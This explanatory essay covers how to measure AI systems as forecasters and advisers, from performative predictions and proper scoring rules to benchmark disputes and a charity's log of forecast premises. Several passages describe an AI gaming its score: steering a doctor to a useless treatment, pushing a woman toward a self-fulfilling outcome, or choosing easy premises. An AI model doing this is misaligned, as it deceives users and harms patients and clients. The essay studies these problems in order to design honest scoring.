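A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose a traffic app publishes a probability *p* that a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, and more drivers stay away as *p* rises, so that the real probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If the app publishes 90%, the real probability is 18%, and if it publishes 10%, the real probability is 82%. But if it publishes 50%, the real probability is also 50%. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast like this always exists if the outcome changes with the forecast without jumps.

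Official decisions often change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half. If distancing always works, every forecast above one half is too high and every other forecast is too low, so no correct forecast exists. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts: many cases without distancing, and few with it. These are correct whatever the officials decide, provided the forecasts affect cases only through that decision. If the public also reads them and stays home, the problem returns.

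Such forecasts are hard to score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system about two treatments, of which A cures half of patients and B cures nobody. If the system forecasts a 50% chance of a cure for A and 0% for B, the doctor chooses A, and the forecast for A scores 0.25. If the system forecasts 0% for A and 1% for B, the doctor chooses B, the patient stays ill, and the forecast for B scores a nearly perfect 0.0001.

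That is an extreme case of a general problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts can influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not what the forecaster believes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail even for conditional forecasts. One of their fixes bases part of the score on how well the user's decision turns out. With a strong enough reward for cures, the system would no longer gain by steering the doctor to B. But someone must then define a good outcome, so the scoring includes a value judgment.

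A performative forecast, one that affects the outcome it predicts, can be honest and accurate but still useless. Suppose a school tells every student that they have a 50% chance of passing an exam. The strong students relax, the weak ones study harder, and half of each group passes. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, but they don't help anyone tell who will pass. If the school had said nothing, perhaps 90% of the strong students and 10% of the weak ones would have passed. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that calibrated forecasts are always achievable when forecasts shape outcomes, but that they may explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

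A forecaster can succeed either by learning how the world works or by steering it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it. An AI system that tells a woman her friend is a hopeless case may persuade her to stop answering his calls, and so help make its forecast come true. Testers can prevent this by sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known, but when the system gives real advice, people hear its forecasts and may act on them.

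### Randomizing the decision

The most direct way to test a causal forecast is to assign the options at random. A charity that can pay rent for only half its applicants might choose them by lottery. Suppose 35 of the 100 winners enter treatment within a month, compared with 45 of the 100 applicants who lose. If only the lottery determined who got the money, withholding it raises the treatment rate by about 10 percentage points. A system that predicted a 40-point rise got the direction right but greatly overestimated the size.

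The lottery shows the average effect of refusal, which may differ from the effect on any one applicant. The results would be the same if refusal pushed 10 people in every 100 into treatment and made no difference to anyone else, or if it pushed 45 into treatment and kept 35 others out. The woman wants to know about her friend, and even the average may not apply to him, because people who ask their friends may differ from people who apply to a charity.

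Sometimes circumstances divide cases almost as randomly as a lottery would, without anyone planning it. Berk (2016) used such a case to study what happened when a parole board received machine-learning forecasts of who would be arrested again. The board released about as many prisoners but apparently chose different ones, and the balance of evidence suggested that re-arrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes. This is a better test of an adviser than accuracy alone, since a board could ignore excellent forecasts. However, researchers can't arrange such accidents, and there may be none for the decision that matters.

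Randomizing also removes the incentive to lie about treatment A. Suppose the doctor tells the system that she will follow its forecasts 95% of the time and choose the other treatment 5% of the time. She multiplies the scores from the 5% of cases by 20, to make up for their rarity, and divides the rest by 0.95. An honest system's expected score is still 0.25, but the dishonest system's is now about 0.5, because A will sometimes cure a patient when the system said it had no chance of working. Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out this method in 2011.

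The drawback is that one patient in twenty gets the treatment the doctor thinks is worse. That might be tolerable when a council tests parking rules, but few people would decide at random whether a friend keeps his home. If an option is morally forbidden, no amount of information about its effects would justify the experiment.

### Replaying a simulated world

In a computer simulation nobody has to suffer the worse option, and the same moment can be played forward many times. FRI uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, show a model a written report of a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. They distinguish three questions, which in the usual notation are:

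- P(Y), a plain forecast that Y will happen.
- P(Y | X), the probability of Y in games where X happens by itself.
- P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen.

For the third, they copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and continue playing. In real life, only one version of events would exist.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) was a much larger version. It tested 24 models and replayed each situation 1,000 times, so forecasts could be compared with a close estimate of the true probability instead of a single outcome. In one test, the models estimated the probability of an event in the game Freeciv, were given a fact about what would happen later in the game, and estimated the probability again. When the new fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models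 moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was wrong, and on average the forecasts were no better after the update than before.

The models did better on a causal question about vaccines. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and asked the models how many would be infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. The models may have done better on this question because textbooks explain how vaccines slow an epidemic, whereas nobody has written much about how one fallen city changes the rest of a Freeciv game. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

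*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well eleven models, allowed to reason at greater length, could predict the effects of edits to Freeciv games. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they did poorly on size. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for assuming that an edit does nothing, all eleven scored below zero in the main setting. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones. Giving one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a game manual and some tools raised its score from −0.60 to 0.13, so better knowledge of how the game works seems to help a great deal.

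The woman could add a placebo to her blind test by also asking for the chance of treatment if she refuses her friend while wearing a green coat, a detail that should make no difference. If adding the coat changes the answer by ten points, a ten-point change for the rent means little.

Models that were good at plain forecasts were not always good at causal ones. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities, but worse than several weaker forecasters at predicting the direction of an edit's effects. Li and colleagues also had four models advise another AI system that was playing the game. Kimi K3 made the best plain forecasts of the four, but the player did slightly worse with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plans. It did better with advice from Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison matters most for judging advice, and it does not support the idea that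 the best forecaster gives the best advice, though with only four advisers the result could be luck.

Both groups found that models' scores in simulated worlds tend to agree with their rankings on real forecasting questions, although in Lee and colleagues' study the agreement with one of three leaderboards was weak. Still, Freeciv's civilizations follow fixed rules, while people adapt to what others do. There is less direct evidence from real questions. In a November 2026 article, Alexander reports that about a year earlier FRI found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at plain ones. The forecasters he spoke to thought AI was improving gradually but still behind the best humans, and they expected better measurements within a few months.

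### Rare disasters and animal pain

Suppose one system gives a dam a 1% chance of failing in any year, and another gives it 0.1%. If 10,000 people live below the dam and would all die if it failed, the first forecast implies 100 expected deaths a year and the second implies 10. That difference could easily determine whether the town should move. But if engineers watch 100 such dams for a year and none fails, they have learned little, because the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% if the first system is right and 90% if the second is.

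Simulations help here because they can produce hundreds of rare events. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, to test models' forecasts for 940 events that each had at most a 5% chance of happening. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. An adviser with this fault would recommend too many precautions against unlikely disasters.

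Forecasters who overestimate rare events in a game may underestimate them elsewhere. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. This proves little by itself, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander presents it as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress.

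With animal pain, more cases may not help at all. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported giving small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a kind of shell they disliked than a kind they preferred. To some people, the crabs seem to be weighing pain against the value of a good shell. Others accept the result but think a crab could make such a trade-off without feeling anything. Even if an AI system predicted every crab's behavior correctly, the two sides would still disagree about whether the crabs feel pain.

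People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what to do. Suppose stunning lobsters before boiling them costs a restaurant 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of suffering if lobsters feel pain. The break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%, so people who put the chance of lobster pain at 30% and at 90% should both favor stunning. But nobody can score either estimate against an outcome, and a good record of forecasting elections does little to support it.

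### Cluelessness about the distant future

The longest-run consequences may be the most important and the least checkable. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman's life. Unknown to him, she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, goes roughly as follows:

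1. If consequentialism is true, whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, however distant.
2. Many ordinary acts affect who will be born, and those people will have descendants of their own, so the effects may never die out.
3. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
4. So if consequentialism is true, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

The usual reply is that people should act on expected consequences, and that the unforeseeable ones cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her. Lenman doubts that complete ignorance justifies treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

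Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), accepts the reply for some cases but not for others. Helping someone across the road may change the traffic and hence who is born decades later, but you have no reason to think that this will make the future better rather than worse. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it reasonable to let the unknown effects cancel. She calls it complex cluelessness when there are reasons to expect some effects to be good and others bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, giving money to prevent malaria saves children, which may change the size of the population and in turn affect economic growth, the environment and political stability.

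An adviser's short-run record is much more useful when a program's distant effects have an expected value of zero than when reasonable estimates of that value vary widely. Suppose a program will do 10 units of good over the next five years. If the expected value of its distant effects is zero, the total is 10, and an accurate five-year forecast is enough to judge the program. If reasonable estimates of that value instead range from −200 to +300, the total is somewhere between −190 and +310, and even a perfect five-year forecast can't show whether the program does more good than harm.

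Some of that range could shrink. Researchers can already study what happened to birth rates in countries where fewer children died, and a system that had accurately forecast such changes decades ahead would deserve some trust in its forecasts for the next few decades. Asking today's models to "forecast" 1990 from 1960 is a poor substitute, because their training data includes what happened. Accuracy also falls with distance, even in a game. In the June study by Lee and colleagues, the average error in nine models' forecasts of quantities was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

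The forecasts also tended to be too low. When forecasters give outcomes a 25% chance of exceeding a number, about a quarter of the outcomes should exceed it. In the November study, Lee and colleagues found that Freeciv outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded such numbers 56% of the time, averaged across the 24 models. In 20-week forecasts of American measles seasons that began between 1928 and 1962, cases exceeded them 82% of the time. Someone who knows about such a bias can correct for it, but only over time spans for which outcomes are already known. No forecaster has a record at 200 years, so nobody knows whether forecasts that far ahead tend to be too high or too low.

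## Measuring an AI's record as a forecaster

When outcomes arrive within weeks or months, a forecaster can build a track record, which is a scored history of predictions made before anyone knew the outcomes. The woman can learn very little from a single case. The system's 60% forecast for her friend failed, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts fail four times in ten.

### The Brier score

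A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared error of their forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

The rule rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. The score the forecaster should expect is:

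p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as they move apart, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Many rules lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would pay to claim certainty. (Even the Brier score can reward dishonesty when a forecast influences the outcome, as with the doctor's two treatments.)

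Under this formula, a forecaster whose probabilities are always 14 percentage points off scores about 0.02 worse (0.14²) than one who knows the true probabilities. A 14-point error can easily push a forecast across the break-even probability and reverse the recommendation, even though 0.02 is a small gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

Suppose 100 tenants are behind with their rent. Sixty have steady jobs, and 6 of them lose their homes. The other 40 have no steady job, and 24 of them lose their homes. Three AI systems forecast each tenant's risk:

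| System | Forecast for the 60 with steady jobs | Forecast for the other 40 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 0.15 |
| C | 30% | 80% | 0.19 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it gave every tenant a 30% risk of losing their home and 30% did, but it doesn't distinguish between tenants. System B is also calibrated, and it separates the tenants at high risk from those at low risk. System C separates them as well as B does and scores better than A, even though it overstates every risk by 20 points.

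Calibration matters when someone has to act on the number. If a charity thinks a grant is worth paying when a tenant's risk of eviction is above 20%, it will pay 40 tenants using B's forecasts and all 100 using C's. The difference arises because C gives 30% to tenants whose real risk is 10%. Once the charity has a record of C's forecasts and their outcomes, it can correct them by reading 30% as 10% and 80% as 60%. A similar correction wouldn't help with A, because A gives every tenant the same number.

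### How many forecasts it takes

The best way to compare two forecasters is to give both the same questions and subtract one's score from the other's on each question. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the true average gap is 0.02. The number of questions needed is then about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 440

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 1,760. With only 100 questions, the same power would require a gap of about 0.042, which is the penalty for being 20 points off every time.

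The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. Thirty forecasts about tenants in the same building may all depend on whether one landlord sells, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

### ForecastBench

FRI runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI systems forecast real events. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from databases on subjects such as stock prices, armed conflicts and economic statistics, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Epoch AI notes that the systems cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. For comparison, 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, answered one set of questions in July 2024.

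*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. But in January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI entries, from xAI and Cassi, by 0.017 Brier points on the public leaderboard. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described this gap as about a year's progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

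In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

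A real gap between two forecasters can still produce high p-values when there are too few questions, so high p-values do not prove that the two are equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

The superforecasters and the newest systems have no questions in common, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, which come from prediction platforms, it subtracts the squared error of the market's own price and converts the result to an index on which higher is better. These index figures are hard to compare across dates. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, against 76.6 for Cassi's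 system, although they had made no new forecasts. Their index fell because the pool of questions had become harder, which moved the whole scale.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in their reputation, but some of its objections are strong. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI was comparing steadily improving machines with a single set of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and a randomized trial found that teams consistently beat individuals. FRI concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. No results appear to be out as of early December. Good Judgment expected another one-off round to become outdated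 in the same way, and asked for a continuing contest on questions from real decision-makers.

The comparison may also be unfair to the AI systems. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares one model with the median of a crowd, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. So a system that falls slightly short of the median could still be more accurate than most individual superforecasters. This problem matters less for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

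Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of FRI's examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Neither resembles what a government or company pays forecasters to predict. FRI also gives forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

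Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, followed up this last point in *The Copier Line* with 423,396 market forecasts. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the few of 527 tests that would succeed by luck. Without that correction, two entrants beat the price: Cassi's system by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters' median by 0.017. Dominus gives these two results more credit than the rest because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out both entrants before the analysis.

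The test was slightly harder than beating the price the forecasters saw. Dominus compared their forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, but the price in the prompt was ten days older and 0.0076 Brier points less accurate. An entrant that copied the price in the prompt would therefore also have tended to score worse than the later price. Many questions also left little room to improve on the price, since half had a market price within five points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

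The most worrying results come from FRI's own baseline models, which lack the tools that outside entrants use. On the index, always answering 50% scores 50, and copying the price in the prompt scores 70.9. The baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is worse than copying it.

A market price is usually a good forecast, and there is nothing wrong with using one. Cassi's system reconsiders its forecast when the market price differs a lot from it, which improved its scores by nearly 0.01. But no market sets a price on whether the woman's friend will enter a clinic, so a score that depends on market prices gives her little evidence of how a system would do on that question.

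Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market data. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. They were right, but a correct forecast of 100% improves on a correct forecast of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, and one success does not show that certainty was justified.

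### FutureEval

In its FutureEval series, Metaculus avoids an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, with three days for each question. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so no bot could join the team through luck on the shared ones.

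Metaculus scores the bot team at 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that side gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots lose 9.5 points. This rule also rewards honesty, and it penalizes overconfidence about rare events much more than the Brier score does. If a dam fails, a forecaster who gave the failure 0.1% does only 0.018 worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 1%, but 230 points worse on the Metaculus score.

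In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 against the professionals, which is roughly like giving the right answer 41% when the professionals give it 50%. In Spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is like giving the right answer 49.4%. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the gap had shrunk again, to −0.26.

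Neither 2026 result is statistically significant. The published p-values are 0.247 for Spring and 0.935 for Summer, but the Spring value is one-sided, and its two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. The Summer gap is smaller, but the Summer figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points in each direction, so they are weaker evidence of equality than the Spring figures. If scores vary as much as they did in Spring, it would take about 1,650 questions to reliably detect a true gap of 1.25.

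Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in Spring, and four did in Summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since all 274 Summer bots together scored −12.08. In Spring the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although there were too few questions of each type to be confident.

AI looks better in open tournaments, but those results are harder to interpret. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a Metaculus bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. That is in the top 3%, but many people answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, it also came 33rd. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such results closer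 to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville wrote a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now considers it close. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

The evidence suggests that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within months. Most users do not have these systems, and Alexander estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Settings also affect accuracy. In a comparison among Metaculus' own bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. A track record therefore applies to a particular combination of model, settings, instructions and search tools, and a user who changes any of these may not get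 the same accuracy.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent general records have done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress, and AI researchers also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

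In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% that September.

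These were human forecasts, but Alexander says the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far. Their errors mostly went in one direction, and Todd traces many of his own to one assumption. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the older trend. One such mistake can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected for it, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

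A recommendation can depend heavily on how AI's abilities will develop. An AI system might advise a student to spend eight years training as a radiologist, or a government to wait before regulating some use of AI. A good record of forecasting elections and inflation would not show that the system can predict what AI will be able to do by then.

### Why an overall score may not cover a particular claim

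Forecasts on subjects other than AI progress probably have their own patterns of error too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some of the most consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

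Good overall calibration can hide such errors because they cancel out. Suppose a system gives an 80% probability to 100 events in health and 100 in housing. If 90 of the health events and 70 of the housing events happen, the overall rate is 160 out of 200, which matches the 80% forecast exactly. But someone who asks about housing will get a probability 10 points too high.

The woman's question also differs from tournament questions in the information available. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. The system has no such sources about her friend. It has only what she typed, which may leave out that he tried a clinic last year and walked out, and general statistics about people like him. Tournaments hardly test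 how well a system forecasts from one person's incomplete account.

Overall scores also don't show which errors would change a decision. Suppose the friend's true chance of treatment is 60%, and the system advises refusing only if the chance is above 45%. On average, the Brier score penalizes forecasts of 45% and 75% equally, because both are 15 points off, but only the 45% forecast reverses the advice.

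### A log of the premises

A record that covers moral advice has to come from moral advice. Suppose a housing charity lets its caseworkers consult an AI system about what clients ought to do. It could log the empirical premises of each recommendation. For the woman, one entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 10:15, before she replied to her friend |
| System | Model version, settings, search tools and full instructions |
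| Recommendation | Refuse to lend the rent |
| Premise | If she refuses, he will enter a residential clinic by April 2 |
| Probability | 60% |
| Recommendation changes at | 45% |
| Baseline forecast | 25%, the share of similar clients who entered a clinic within 30 days |
| Evidence that settles it | A clinic's admission record |
| What she did | Refused |
| Outcome and scores | No admission; system 0.36, baseline 0.0625 |

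The charity should save the forecast before the client acts on the advice, not just before the outcome. If the woman tells her friend that she is refusing and he swears at her, a forecast made after that uses information that wasn't available when the system gave its advice. The log also has to include cases in which clients ignored the advice, because otherwise it will contain only forecasts for people who found the system convincing. The charity should also log the system's forecast of a 20% chance of treatment if she lends the money, but leave it unscored because she did not lend it.

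Someone other than the system should choose the premises it is scored on. A system that picks its own can fill the log with easy ones, even unintentionally. If it averages 0.25 on 10 difficult premises, no better than always saying 50%, and 0.01 on 90 obvious ones, its overall score is an impressive 0.034. Caseworkers and clients could draw up the list, starting with the decisive premises, and give the same list to every system under test. If there are too many cases to follow up, the charity should select some at random, since caseworkers will tend to remember the dramatic ones.

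The system must not have access to the answers, and the simplest protection is to test it only on outcomes that have not happened yet. Testing it on last year's cases would be quicker, but it may have learned about some of them in training, and a search engine can return pages updated after the event. A forecast is also worthless as a test if the system can read the outcome in the charity's own files, such as in a case note that says "client's friend now in treatment".

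A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, so it needs a baseline. If 2% of clients lose their homes each month, a forecaster who says 2% for everyone scores about 0.02, which looks excellent. The charity can use its own past rates as the baseline and calculate how much of the baseline's error a system removes. In the earlier example with 100 tenants, system B's score of 0.15 is 29% lower than the 0.21 that system A got by saying 30% for everyone.

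The client's own guess is a second baseline. Dominus argues that any test that gives a system a strong forecast in its instructions should measure what the system adds to it. The same applies in ordinary conversation, because if the client writes that her friend "always promises and never goes", a system that answers 10% may just be repeating her opinion. The caseworker could ask for her probability before showing her the system's, and score both.

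The charity should also report scores by subject, such as evictions, drug treatment and family disputes. At 440 questions per subject, comparing two systems across 12 subjects would need about 5,300 forecasts, more than a small charity is likely to follow up in a year. It could share a log with other charities that word their questions in the same way. But large calibration errors show up with far fewer forecasts. If a system gives each of 100 clients an 80% chance of staying off heroin, and only 60 do, the shortfall of 20 is five times the standard error of 4. The charity would then have good reason to stop relying on those forecasts, even if the system predicts elections well.

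## Predicting how people will react

A log like the charity's can be used to score predictions about whether the friend will enter a clinic, but the woman may care just as much about how he takes her refusal. If he will feel so betrayed that he cuts her off, and she is the only person who still checks on him, refusing looks worse even if it gets him into treatment. Much moral advice involves predictions like this. A nurse deciding whether to report a colleague wants to know if the rest of the ward will side with the colleague, and a man considering a vasectomy wants to know how likely he is to regret it.

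A system may predict people's behavior well and their feelings badly, so behavior, reported feelings and later endorsement each need a separate question with its own date. Behavior is what the friend does, such as answering her calls. A reported feeling is what he says when someone asks how he feels. Later endorsement is his view, after time to think, of whether she treated him rightly. He might shout at her in March, enter a clinic in April and still believe in December that a real friend would have paid.

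Saying that someone would consent if asked is also a prediction, but even a correct prediction is not consent. If the woman is sure her neighbor would lend her his car, she should still ask him before taking it. The prediction matters much more when the person cannot answer, as with an unconscious patient.

### From survey experiments to field trials

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments, which used representative samples of Americans and covered 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would answer under each condition, and the difference between conditions was its forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real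 effects, which equaled or beat human forecasters.

That was a striking result for a model that is now very old, but a correlation shows only whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is twice too large. An adviser weighing a small benefit against a downside that is sure to happen needs to know how large the benefit is.

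*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the sizes of treatment effects. Vivalt wrote the questions, with AI help, from the plans that economists file publicly before running a trial, and used only results released after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models could not search the web. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a school test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

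Most effects in such trials are small, so small errors are fairly easy to achieve, and a comparison with simple rules is more informative. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

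These are causal forecasts, and they are much better than the ones models made about edits to Freeciv games. One reason may be that a trial plan describes the people, the program and the outcome in detail. Vivalt found that trials with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, and warns that well-documented trials may be the easiest. About half of the usable results also dropped out because they did not match a question closely enough. The woman's few paragraphs about her friend give much less detail than a trial plan.

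How accurately language models predict people's reactions also depends on the subject. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which test people in real-world settings. Accuracy was lower when the experiments concerned ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, and users who want moral advice are quite likely to be asking about one of these.

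### When simulated people are realistic but wrong

Many users check a simulation by whether its simulated people answer like real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows why this check is unreliable. It used an experiment that tested 11 ways of persuading people about climate change on 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older models predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act, all on scales from 0 to 100.

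The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only about 4 for the regressions.

Li and Ji tried to improve the models by showing them answers from similar respondents. This improved their predictions of individuals but worsened their estimates of the effects in eight of nine comparisons. For action, the error of Claude 3 Haiku's estimates rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A developer who had only the untreated group's answers would have chosen the version that was shown similar respondents' answers.

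The models predicted behavior least accurately. Their errors for individuals were 41 to 43 points for action, compared with 15 to 18 for beliefs and policy support. They seem to have based their predictions of what people would do on what people thought. Belief and action had a correlation of only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants. The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory linking values to behavior.

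An adviser that assumes people who approve of a rule will follow it would overestimate compliance. Suppose a hospital asks whether to require staff to report colleagues who drink on duty. A system might correctly predict that 90% of staff will approve of the rule, and then assume that most of them will follow it when the colleague is a friend.

### Predicting one particular person

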